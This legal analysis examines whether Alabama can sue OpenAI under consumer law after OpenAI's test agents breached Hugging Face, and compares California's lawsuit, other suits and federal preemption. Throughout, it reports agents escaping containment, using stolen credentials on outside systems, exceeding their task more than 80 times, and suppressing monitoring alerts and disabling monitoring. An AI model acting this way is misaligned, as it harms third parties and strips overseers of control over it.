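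In a private lawsuit, by contrast, a consumer must show that an unlawful practice caused "monetary damage", according to the Code of Alabama's *Section 8-19-10* (2023). A consumer who wins gets their actual losses or $100, whichever is greater, and a judge can instead award up to three times the losses. Consumers cannot bring class actions, in which one person sues for a large group. Few people would sue alone over $100, so enforcement depends heavily on the attorney general.

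He can also sue for damages on behalf of named people, but he can recover only their actual losses and legal costs, not the $100 minimum or triple damages. No losses are known in Alabama, so such a claim would currently be worth nothing.

Hugging Face clearly lost money rebuilding compromised machines, replacing credentials and hiring outside specialists. But it is not a consumer, and the act lets non-consumers recover damages for violations of only two of its 27 clauses, neither of them the catch-all. Alabama could use the losses as evidence of how serious the breach was, but probably could not recover them under this act.

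### Exemptions and the knowledge defence

The exemptions are little help to OpenAI. The Code of Alabama's *Section 8-19-7* (2023) exempts media companies that unknowingly publish misleading advertisements and some sellers that repeat a supplier's claims. It also exempts insurance, banks, the regulated activities of utilities, violations of the federal consumer credit law, and activities covered by certain other state laws, including Alabama's securities law. It does not exempt research or software. A defendant must prove that an exemption applies. The securities exemption might matter if the state found that OpenAI had misled investors about safety, because the state would probably have to pursue that claim under a different law.

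OpenAI has a more useful defence in the Code of Alabama's *§ 8-19-13* (2026). A defendant in a civil case can win by showing that it probably did not "knowingly" commit the violation. Although the catch-all clause does not require knowledge, this section makes knowledge relevant and places the burden of proof on OpenAI.

The act's definition of knowledge makes the defence harder to use because it includes both actual awareness and "such awareness as a reasonable person should have" in the circumstances. OpenAI can show that its staff did not connect their agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. But it would also have to show that a reasonable company would not have realised sooner that something was wrong, and the alert of 27 June makes that difficult.

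The defence also depends on which practice the state challenges. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening, but staff deliberately ran the tests with reduced safeguards. For a deception claim, the defence would depend on whether OpenAI knew, or should have known, that what it told customers was misleading. Even if the people who wrote the system card had not heard about the problems with Artifactory, the defence might fail if a reasonable company would have made sure they had.

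### Injunctions

Before suing for an injunction, the attorney general normally has to give the company a reasonable opportunity to meet him and settle the dispute. He can skip this step if he determines that the company plans to continue its unlawful practices, or that it is about to leave the state or hide its property. OpenAI would probably get that opportunity.

If the talks failed, a judge could order OpenAI to stop an unlawful practice, temporarily or permanently, and grant "other appropriate relief". For a deception claim, the order might require OpenAI to correct a safety document. An order restricting tests in California would go further, and the judge would first have to accept that the tests are commerce and affect Alabamians.

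Breaking an injunction carries a much larger penalty than an ordinary violation. The Code of Alabama's *Section 8-19-11* (2023) sets a maximum penalty of $25,000 for each breach of an order, and the court must also hold the offender in contempt. For continuous and wilful violations of the act, a judge can ban a company from doing business in Alabama. A ban would be an extreme response to the facts known so far, but the possibility gives a company a strong reason to obey.

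### How large the penalties could be

The ordinary civil penalty is at most $2,000 for each knowing violation. The state would have to prove knowledge, but the broader definition also applies here, and it includes what a reasonable person should have known.

The penalty section gives no method for counting violations, and the total penalty depends heavily on the count. The numbers of documents and consumers in the examples below are hypothetical.

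| What the court counts as a violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| The breach as a whole | 1 | $2,000 |
| Each misleading document | 3 | $6,000 |
| Each affected consumer | 1,000 | $2 million |
| Each affected consumer | 100,000 | $200 million |

If the breach counted as one violation, the penalty would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting each affected consumer could make it substantial, but the state would have to explain how the violation affected each of them. If "affected" meant that the agents took a person's data, no Alabamian is known to have been affected. Counting consumers makes more sense for deception, where the state could try to count every Alabamian who bought a subscription while a misleading claim was online. OpenAI would answer that few of them saw the claim. A judge might well choose a number in between.

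OpenAI could avoid penalties altogether by proving that it had "established reasonable procedures to comply" with the act. The procedures would have to address consumer law, so a well-designed test environment might not be enough. A process for checking that public safety claims were accurate would be more relevant, especially if staff had used it for the GPT-5.6 system card.

If the state won penalties, the money would go to the account of the office that brought the case, and the court would also have to award that office its legal fees. This gives the attorney general some financial reason to sue, but little if the judge counted only one violation.

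### The deadline for suing

The state may not have long to decide whether to sue. Under the Code of Alabama's *§ 8-19-14* (2026), nobody can sue more than one year after they discovered, or reasonably should have discovered, the practice at issue. The outer limit is four years.

OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach on 21 July 2026, so the state would be safest suing by 21 July 2027, about six months after Robertson takes office. The state could argue for a later date if its claim depended on facts that OpenAI published only in August, or on internal records the state had not yet seen, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument. Slow negotiations over the subpoena therefore favour OpenAI, and Robertson could reasonably ask the company to agree in writing to extend the deadline while the negotiations continue.

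## Other legal actions over the breach and OpenAI's safety

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on 16 November 2026, while Alabama was still collecting records. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which cites the BBC. Bonta has broader laws to work with than Alabama's attorney general does, and OpenAI is based in California.

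The table compares Alabama's investigation with the main lawsuits and a subpoena from another group of states. The two actions from June 2026 began before the breach and concern ChatGPT's effects on its users.

| Claimant | Law | Stage | Conduct alleged or under investigation | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama's attorney general | The Alabama Act | Investigation; subpoena dated 20 August | Testing without adequate safeguards or oversight | Only records so far |
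| California's attorney general | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Lawsuit, 16 November | Testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and misleading the public about it | Changes to OpenAI's practices, civil penalties, repayment of money and surrender of profits |
| A public interest law nonprofit | California law | Lawsuit, by late September | Failing to rein in agents that OpenAI knew were out of control | A ruling that OpenAI is liable for the breach |
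| Public Citizen and other nonprofits | California law on unfair business practices | Lawsuit, 12 November | Developing AI that the companies' own leaders call a threat to humanity | A halt to development of the most advanced models |
| Florida's attorney general | Florida consumer law, negligence, product liability, fraud and nuisance | Lawsuit, 1 June | Marketing ChatGPT while concealing its risks | Penalties, damages, an injunction and surrender of profits |
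| A group of states including New York and Colorado | State investigative powers | Subpoena, 12 June | ChatGPT's effects on users | Only records |

No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI broke the law in any of these cases.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta had opened an investigation by early September. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued about seven weeks later.

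The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is against OpenAI Foundation and the main for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. The state makes two claims: that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, and that its testing is a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state's lawyers make their allegations "based on information and belief", the usual wording for things they have reason to believe but have not yet proved.

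#### Why California calls the breach foreseeable

OpenAI's most obvious defence is that nobody at the company wanted or expected the attack. Bonta's lawyers answer that it was "entirely foreseeable", and in the complaint they offer these facts:

- OpenAI knew that its models could find new security flaws and carry out attacks on their own, and had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.
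- It knew that the models behaved unpredictably and sometimes did destructive or deceptive things to finish a task.
- It deliberately left out safeguards during testing that it used in its public products.
- It ran the tests in a flawed environment without proper oversight.
- In the weeks before the breach, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

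The last of these is the most persuasive, and OpenAI's technical report supports it. For example, on 27 June, on-call staff traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym and let the run continue. OpenAI's knowledge of its models' capabilities and unpredictability proves less, because a company that tested the same models safely would have known the same things.

One allegation looks inaccurate. The lawyers write that OpenAI, by its own account, learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's published timeline, Hugging Face announced the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI's own staff then linked it to OpenAI's agents. The error does not help OpenAI much, since it still noticed the escape late.

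#### More than 80 losses of control

Bonta also alleges that the breach was part of a pattern. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The agents' other targets included databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Mills's *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (2026) describes at least 80 as undisclosed, apparently confusing the total with the undisclosed number. It also reports that some of the incidents involved access to personally identifiable information.

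How much this striking number proves depends on which incidents OpenAI counted and when they were discovered. An agent that opened a forbidden web page is much weaker evidence than one that entered a health database. Bonta's lawyers write that OpenAI and others identified similar attacks after the Hugging Face breach. An incident that OpenAI discovered in September cannot show what it should have expected in July, but it can help show that the danger continues.

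The same is true of two later reports that Bonta cites. Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that in early October OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The October finding may particularly interest Alabama because it makes it more plausible that agents were behind the disconnected monitoring systems alleged in the letter from the fifteen attorneys general, though there is still no public proof.

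#### The unfair competition claim

California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and each is a separate ground for a claim. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law. It is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to. California's courts have not agreed on one test for unfairness to consumers. Some weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness, while others look for a conflict with a policy found in existing law.

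Bonta accuses OpenAI of carelessness and deception. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes the state's objections to OpenAI's "deficient safety procedures" and "misleading statements to consumers and the public".

California has a clear advantage over Alabama in a case based on carelessness. Its legislature expressly banned unfair practices, so Bonta does not have to show that OpenAI's conduct was unconscionable. He also has to prove only a "business" practice, whereas the Alabama Act requires "trade or commerce". Testing a research model fits California's term better, because a company can test a model as part of its business without selling it.

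The deception claim is harder to assess. The lawyers write that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests "under strict control and with constant oversight", in environments strong enough to contain the models. That wording is the lawyers' own, and it is stronger than the most relevant promises OpenAI is known to have published before the breach, such as "restricted egress by default". If California can show that OpenAI made a promise as strong as this paraphrase, both states will have a much better deception case.

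Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Such a failure could be powerful evidence if OpenAI had told the public it followed those policies, as in the FTC's case against Uber.

#### What California wants from the unfair competition claim

Smalley reports that California is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Alabama's maximum is only slightly lower, at $2,000, and as in Alabama, the total would depend on how the court counted violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge in that case had counted individual pieces of marketing. Bonta would have to find something similar to count. OpenAI published only a few relevant safety documents, though many people may have seen them.

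He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from its risky practices, according to Boone. Those profits seem hard for a judge to calculate, because OpenAI did not sell the internal research model and the breach cost it money. The state might instead argue that weaker safeguards let the company develop its commercial models faster, but it would have to put a value on the time saved.

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the lawsuit seeks monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists civil penalties and "equitable relief", which covers orders to do something or to return money (restitution). Damages would compensate victims for their losses, while restitution under the law at issue generally covers only money that the company obtained from people through the unlawful practice. Hugging Face's clean-up costs would therefore probably not qualify for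 restitution, because OpenAI never received that money.

#### The public nuisance claim

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean air or a passable road. In California, it must affect a considerable number of people at the same time. Section 3494 of the state's Civil Code lets public officials have a nuisance "abated", meaning ended or repaired.

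States have extended this old idea to modern products, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it feared that nuisance law would otherwise have no limits.

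The breach is an awkward example of a public nuisance because it lasted a few days and mainly harmed one company. Bonta therefore relies on the danger that OpenAI's testing poses to everyone else. His lawyers argue in the complaint that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' "unsafe experiments". Barmann reports that the state also fears agents could interfere with power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems and financial institutions.

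These fears are reasonable, but nothing published about OpenAI's agents suggests that they have done such damage. A judge can stop a nuisance before anyone is hurt, but would normally want good evidence that harm is likely. The other incidents are therefore more useful to Bonta here than in showing what OpenAI knew in July. The claim would be fairly strong if many of them involved sensitive systems and some happened after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, but too speculative if most were trivial.

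A successful nuisance claim could give California considerable influence over how OpenAI tests its models, because the judge could order specific precautions and require the company to prove it had taken them. People worried about another breach would benefit more from such an order than from a penalty.

#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards. In a statement that Smalley quotes from CNBC, OpenAI said it had notified the affected organisations and created a framework for identifying and disclosing such behaviour. Mills reports that on the day Bonta sued, the company announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing.

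The complaint about being singled out is politically understandable but legally weak, since an attorney general does not have to sue every company with the same problem. It might even hurt OpenAI, which would find it harder to argue that the breach was unforeseeable if every major laboratory knew that agents could escape control. Much depends on when the other laboratories found out, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents only after the breach.

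OpenAI's improvements are a better answer because a judge may see less need for an injunction if the company has already fixed the main problems, though they do not excuse what happened in July. The outside evaluators could be especially helpful if they also cover research models that OpenAI never plans to release.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI cooperated. Bonta's lawyers write that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Pusateri told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

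Pusateri's statements are not a legal defence. Defendants in California generally have thirty days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer may not be due until mid-December.

### What Alabama could borrow

Alabama cannot use California's Unfair Competition Law or nuisance statute. It also lacks the influence that Bonta gained when OpenAI changed its corporate structure in 2025. KQED reports that the company tied its for-profit restructuring to an agreement with him. The agreement is binding, and its security commitments include an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. Alabama does not appear to be a party to the agreement.

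Another California law requires the largest developers of the most powerful AI models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The first page of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but a violation of the AI law could in principle also count as an "unlawful" business practice, and Alabama would have no comparable option.

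Alabama could more easily reuse California's factual allegations. It could cite the same warnings from May and June to argue that OpenAI should have expected an escape, and look for the public assurances that California paraphrases. Alabama would still have to prove these facts itself, because another state's allegations are not evidence.

OpenAI's admission about the 80 incidents is perhaps the most useful result of California's case so far. Alabama's subpoena already covers documents on any other unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model. Alabama can now point to a known set of incidents, which makes its request more specific and harder to dismiss as speculative. OpenAI would also struggle to argue that identifying the incidents is too burdensome, because it has already counted them.

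OpenAI sent California mostly blog posts and redacted messages, which raises the question of whether it did the same with Alabama. Robertson said in September only that Alabama had not received everything it wanted. If Alabama received similar material, further negotiation may achieve little without a court order.

Alabama could consider its own nuisance claim. Alabama law defines a nuisance as anything that causes "hurt, inconvenience, or damage" to another, and allows the state to sue to end a public nuisance. The state would not have to show that testing a research model is trade or commerce, or that careless testing is unconscionable, which are the two largest legal difficulties with the Alabama Act. But it would have to show that the testing endangers Alabamians in general, and no Alabamian is known to have been harmed. A judge in Montgomery might also ask why Alabama should supervise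 a San Francisco laboratory when California is already trying to.

### The nonprofits' lawsuits

At least one private organisation sued over the breach before Bonta did. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes a public interest law nonprofit's case in a California state court. The nonprofit argues that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law" by failing to rein in hundreds of agents that it knew were running without proper safeguards. It would be difficult to prove that OpenAI knew this. OpenAI says its staff knew in June that agents were misusing an internal service, but did not notice the July escape until the attack on Hugging Face was over.

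The lawsuit of 12 November is much more ambitious because it seeks to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed it in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

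Those warnings embarrass the companies, but a warning about future danger does not show that today's development is unlawful. The nonprofits are also asking one trial judge to stop a large part of an industry, a decision most judges would prefer to leave to legislators.

Since 2004, private claimants under California's Unfair Competition Law, unlike attorneys general, have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The state Supreme Court made this easier for nonprofits in 2023, when it held that an organisation can meet the requirement by spending staff time and other resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The cost of the lawsuit itself does not count. Private claimants also cannot collect the law's civil penalties.

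### Florida and the other ChatGPT cases

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, more than a month before the agents escaped. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a complaint of more than 80 pages, filed in Highlands County, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. That is five times Alabama's ordinary maximum.

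Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI has ten counts, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. The first three allege unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, and a fourth concerns children's data. The rest allege negligence, gross negligence, a defective product, failure to warn users, fraudulent statements about safety, and public nuisance.

Alabama could follow Florida in treating unconscionable conduct as a separate violation that does not depend on deception. If a Florida court accepts that approach, Alabama could cite the decision, though it would not be binding. Most of Florida's other counts are less useful to Alabama because they depend on harm to people who used ChatGPT, and no one at Hugging Face had bought or used the agents that broke in.

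The Florida Attorney General's Office also has a separate criminal investigation of OpenAI. It too began before the breach.

The multistate subpoena of 12 June is even less closely related. It concerned ChatGPT's effects on its users, and the states issued it about a month before the agents reached Hugging Face. Boone reports that by mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, including children. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

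These cases show that attorneys general have less difficulty suing over a product that people in their states use. They can identify the users, the advertising and the harm. Alabama has none of these for the breach, so a link between OpenAI's testing and its sales is very important to the state's investigation.

### Why computer-crime law raises a different question

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. It makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, and other parts cover damage to computers. The Justice Department prosecutes these crimes, so Alabama could not bring a federal criminal case.

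The agents' lack of authorisation would be easy to show, because Hugging Face had not let them into its internal systems and they used stolen credentials. OpenAI had permission to run attacks on its own test machines, but only Hugging Face could allow access to its systems.

The main difficulty in a criminal case would be proving intent. A company is generally criminally liable when an employee breaks the law while working for it and at least partly to benefit it, so prosecutors would have to find someone at OpenAI who meant the agents to enter computers without permission. Staff did intend the agents to attack targets, but ones that OpenAI had set up for the purpose. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but existing law does not treat a computer program as a person who can commit a crime.

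Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing "wilful blindness", meaning that someone believed a fact was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. An email might be enough if a manager wrote in it that agents were probably breaking into outside systems and told staff not to check. The decision of 27 June falls well short of this, because staff investigated the alert and seem to have misjudged it.

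A consumer-protection case is possible even if no one committed a crime, because the Alabama Act defines knowledge more broadly than federal criminal law does. Carelessness about the warnings in June might defeat OpenAI's defence under the Act, while a federal prosecutor would have to prove much more.

Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement, and the fifteen attorneys general named the FBI in their August letter. As of early December 2026, no federal agency appears to have announced charges or publicly confirmed an investigation of OpenAI. Federal investigators often work in secret, so an investigation may be under way.

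### What Hugging Face could claim

Hugging Face has the clearest losses and could bring several kinds of claim, but it does not appear to have sued OpenAI or announced a settlement.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows victims to sue, in addition to allowing criminal prosecution. Hugging Face would have to show a qualifying harm, and the simplest to show would be losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems counts, so the company could probably meet that threshold. But it would face the same problem of proving intent. Congress also barred lawsuits under the act for negligent software design, so it would be hard to base the case on a badly designed agent or test environment.

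California's computer-crime law also lets the owner of a computer sue. It requires that someone "knowingly" gained access, so it would raise much the same difficulty.

Negligence looks more promising because Hugging Face would not have to prove that anyone intended the attack. It would argue that OpenAI had a duty to contain its agents, did not take reasonable care to do so, and thereby caused the clean-up costs. The warnings in May and June would be central, as they are in California's case. OpenAI could reply that negligence law often does not cover purely financial losses. Hugging Face would answer that the agents had compromised its machines and changed its code, which is closer to property damage.

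A contract claim might be simpler still, because a company can break a contract without meaning to. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so it had presumably accepted terms of service that restrict what customers can do on the platform. Hugging Face would have to show that those terms covered what the agents did. The terms might also limit the compensation either side could claim.

The companies have good reasons to settle privately. Hugging Face could recover its costs without revealing more about its security in court, and OpenAI could avoid handing over internal records that California and Alabama also want. They also have time to negotiate, since Hugging Face generally has two years to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which would give it until about July 2028.

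## State consumer law and federal authority over AI

No federal law in force appears to stop Alabama from investigating or suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. President Donald Trump's administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI, but it has mostly targeted laws written for AI, and Marshall is using a general consumer law from 1981. Congress could still prevent this use of the law, though the main House bills of 2026 probably would not.

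### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so it overrides state law where the two conflict. Congress can preempt state law expressly by saying in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also infer preemption if a company cannot obey both laws, if the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or if federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law.

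Congress has passed no statute on how companies must contain AI agents during tests, so Alabama's investigation has little federal law to conflict with. Even the FTC accepts that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, as Moriarty (2026) notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. Alabama's legislature also told judges to follow federal interpretations of deception, which makes a conflict less likely.

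Some state laws apply only to AI. Alabama adopted one in 2026 on how health insurers use AI to handle claims, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). California and New York have passed safety laws for developers of the most powerful models. California's took effect in January 2026 and New York's will take effect in January 2027, according to EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws* (2026). The Alabama Act, by contrast, applies to OpenAI in the same way it applies to a car dealer.

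Federal law can preempt even a general state law. In the 1980s, state attorneys general wrote guidelines on airline fare advertising and threatened to enforce them under their ordinary consumer-protection laws. The US Supreme Court stopped them in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), because Congress had barred states from enforcing any law "relating to" airline rates, routes or services. If Congress preempted state laws on AI development in equally broad terms, Alabama could lose its case even if its statute is old and general.

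### Federal action since December 2025

| Federal action | Status | Would it stop Alabama's investigation? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on state AI laws | Signed 11 December 2025 | No |
| Justice Department filings against Colorado and Minnesota laws | April and August 2026 | No; both states wrote those laws for AI |
| FTC policy statement on AI accuracy | Proposed 1 July 2026 | No; it concerns laws that change what AI models tell users |
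| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | House discussion draft, 4 June 2026 | No; it exempts general laws |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Probably not, but it might affect a settlement |
| Senate draft on catastrophic risks | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text | Unclear |

#### The executive order

In his order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump complained that excessive state regulation holds back American companies. He told the US attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge "State AI laws" that conflict with his policy. He did not define that phrase, and a lawyer could try to stretch it to cover any state law used against an AI company. But his example was a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, and he wrote about states "enacting" AI laws, which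 both suggest he meant laws written specifically for AI.

Even on the broadest reading, the AI executive order could not block Alabama's investigation. Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that a president generally cannot preempt state law on his own. He can only direct federal officials, who then need a legal argument that a court will accept.

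One argument Trump suggested is that some state laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had made a similar argument in September 2025. Bullock thinks this argument would probably fail against the best-known state AI laws. He relies on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that state laws affecting trade between states generally survive unless they deliberately favour local businesses. An older test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), also lets courts strike down a law whose burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

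The Alabama Act does not favour Alabama companies, and producing records is a modest burden. OpenAI would have a better argument if an Alabama judge ordered it to change how it runs every test in California, because the burden would be much greater and the benefit to Alabamians would be hard to measure.

Trump also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Bullock estimates that more than $21 billion is at stake nationally and considers the threat the part of the order most likely to influence states, especially poorer conservative ones. Federal officials have no clear ground for withholding Alabama's money over Marshall's investigation, because he is not enforcing an AI law.

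#### The Justice Department

Both of the department's main interventions came after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued. xAI challenged Colorado's discrimination law on 9 April 2026, and the department asked to join the case two weeks later. On 27 April a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until the court had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, Faegre Drinker reports. Colorado has since replaced the law.

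In August the department supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the making of fake nude images of people. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its view in someone else's case (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). The department does not appear to have opposed any state's use of general consumer law against OpenAI over the breach.

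The Justice Department announced a separate AI task force in November. It will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). The task force could in principle investigate the breach, but that would not prevent Alabama from doing so too.

#### The FTC's proposed policy

Trump told the FTC to explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that force AI models to alter truthful answers. The FTC (2026) responded with a proposed statement that uses Colorado's law as its example. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) objected that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place. Alabama has not asked OpenAI to change any model's answers, so this dispute does not affect its investigation.

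The proposal could even help Alabama. The FTC argues in it that AI companies make implied promises to their customers, such as that a chatbot will try to be accurate. Moriarty, a privacy lawyer who once advised the FTC's chair, says the same reasoning could cover an expectation that customers' data is reasonably secure. Alabama might go further and argue that people who buy ChatGPT expect its maker to keep its agents under control, then ask a judge to give the FTC's reasoning "great weight". That would be a stretch, because the statement is only a proposal and, as Moriarty points out, the FTC rejected a similarly broad theory in the *International Harvester* tractor case.

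#### Bills in Congress

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft that would have limited state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that it would have left in place generally applicable state laws and common-law remedies, such as a negligence claim. California's safety law for AI developers appeared much more likely to be preempted. The law firm DLA Piper similarly found in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could preempt three state laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced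 models.

Obernolte and Trahan followed it with the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan lists as pending in a House committee. According to the bill-tracking service PolicyRisk, this bill would limit the states more narrowly. They could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risks, but they could still enforce general laws that do not target developers.

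The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The power over internal use matters because OpenAI says it never meant to release the model behind most of the breach. But the secretary would have to find such a risk first, and the known harm to Hugging Face may fall well short of catastrophic.

Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, are working on a different approach, a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the government block a model's release and would override state AI laws. By mid-September, the senators had not published the wording that would determine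 whether "AI laws" includes general consumer laws. A power to block releases would not by itself have prevented the July tests.

Other lawmakers cited the breach when they introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). Like the other bills, it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is possible. Robertson will therefore probably take office with her powers intact, though they could change before a case over the breach reached trial.

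### The case for state enforcement

In *Alabama AG warns Americans' 'worst fears' about AI are true*, Yaffee (2026) reports that Marshall calls the breach an "AI lab leak" and argues it proved people's fears about AI are "not just theoretical". Marshall wants states to protect consumers without holding back innovation or the country's competitiveness. Enforcing an existing law fits that aim fairly well, because it adds no paperwork for companies that have done nothing wrong.

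Robertson mainly argues that attorneys general can act faster than Congress, where policymaking "goes on or doesn't go on", as Knowles reported. Events partly support her. The fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI within two weeks of its disclosure, and Alabama's subpoena followed in the same month. Congress had still not passed a law on the subject in early December. But fifteen weeks after the subpoena, Alabama had not announced a claim. OpenAI had meanwhile improved its safeguards without waiting for the state or Congress.

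Another advantage of general consumer law is that legislators do not have to predict each new danger. Few would have thought to ban a company from letting its test agents break into a website for sharing AI models. An attorney general can ask afterwards whether the company's conduct was deceptive or unconscionable, though those words fit the breach awkwardly.

Many attorneys general want federal rules as well. In September a bipartisan group of 26 urged Congress to regulate AI quickly without preempting state regulation, and to give states full power to enforce the federal rules. Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, compared AI to aircraft and aspirin, which the government already regulates for safety (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026)). This position is more persuasive than relying on state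 investigations alone, because federal officials could set technical standards and states could act if federal enforcement was too weak.

Without such a law, attorneys general are becoming what Ashley Taylor, a partner at Troutman Pepper Locke, calls "de facto AI regulators". He thinks Alabama's investigation is a warning to the whole industry to be careful about containment. He also expects Alabama to share OpenAI's responses with other states, which would then not have to repeat every request.

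### The case against it

#### Fifty different standards

Trump wants one national standard instead of "50 discordant State ones". Some Democrats agree. Scott Peters, a California congressman who supports the FRONTIER Act, favours uniform safety standards over a fifty-state patchwork, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The states passed 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 per cent more than the year before, S&P Global reports, citing the tracking firm Multistate.ai.

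Marshall has added nothing to that count, but a state can also create a standard through an investigation. A company can read a statute before it acts, but if Alabama decided after the breach that OpenAI's monitoring had been unconscionably weak, OpenAI would learn the standard too late to follow it. Another state might also choose a different standard.

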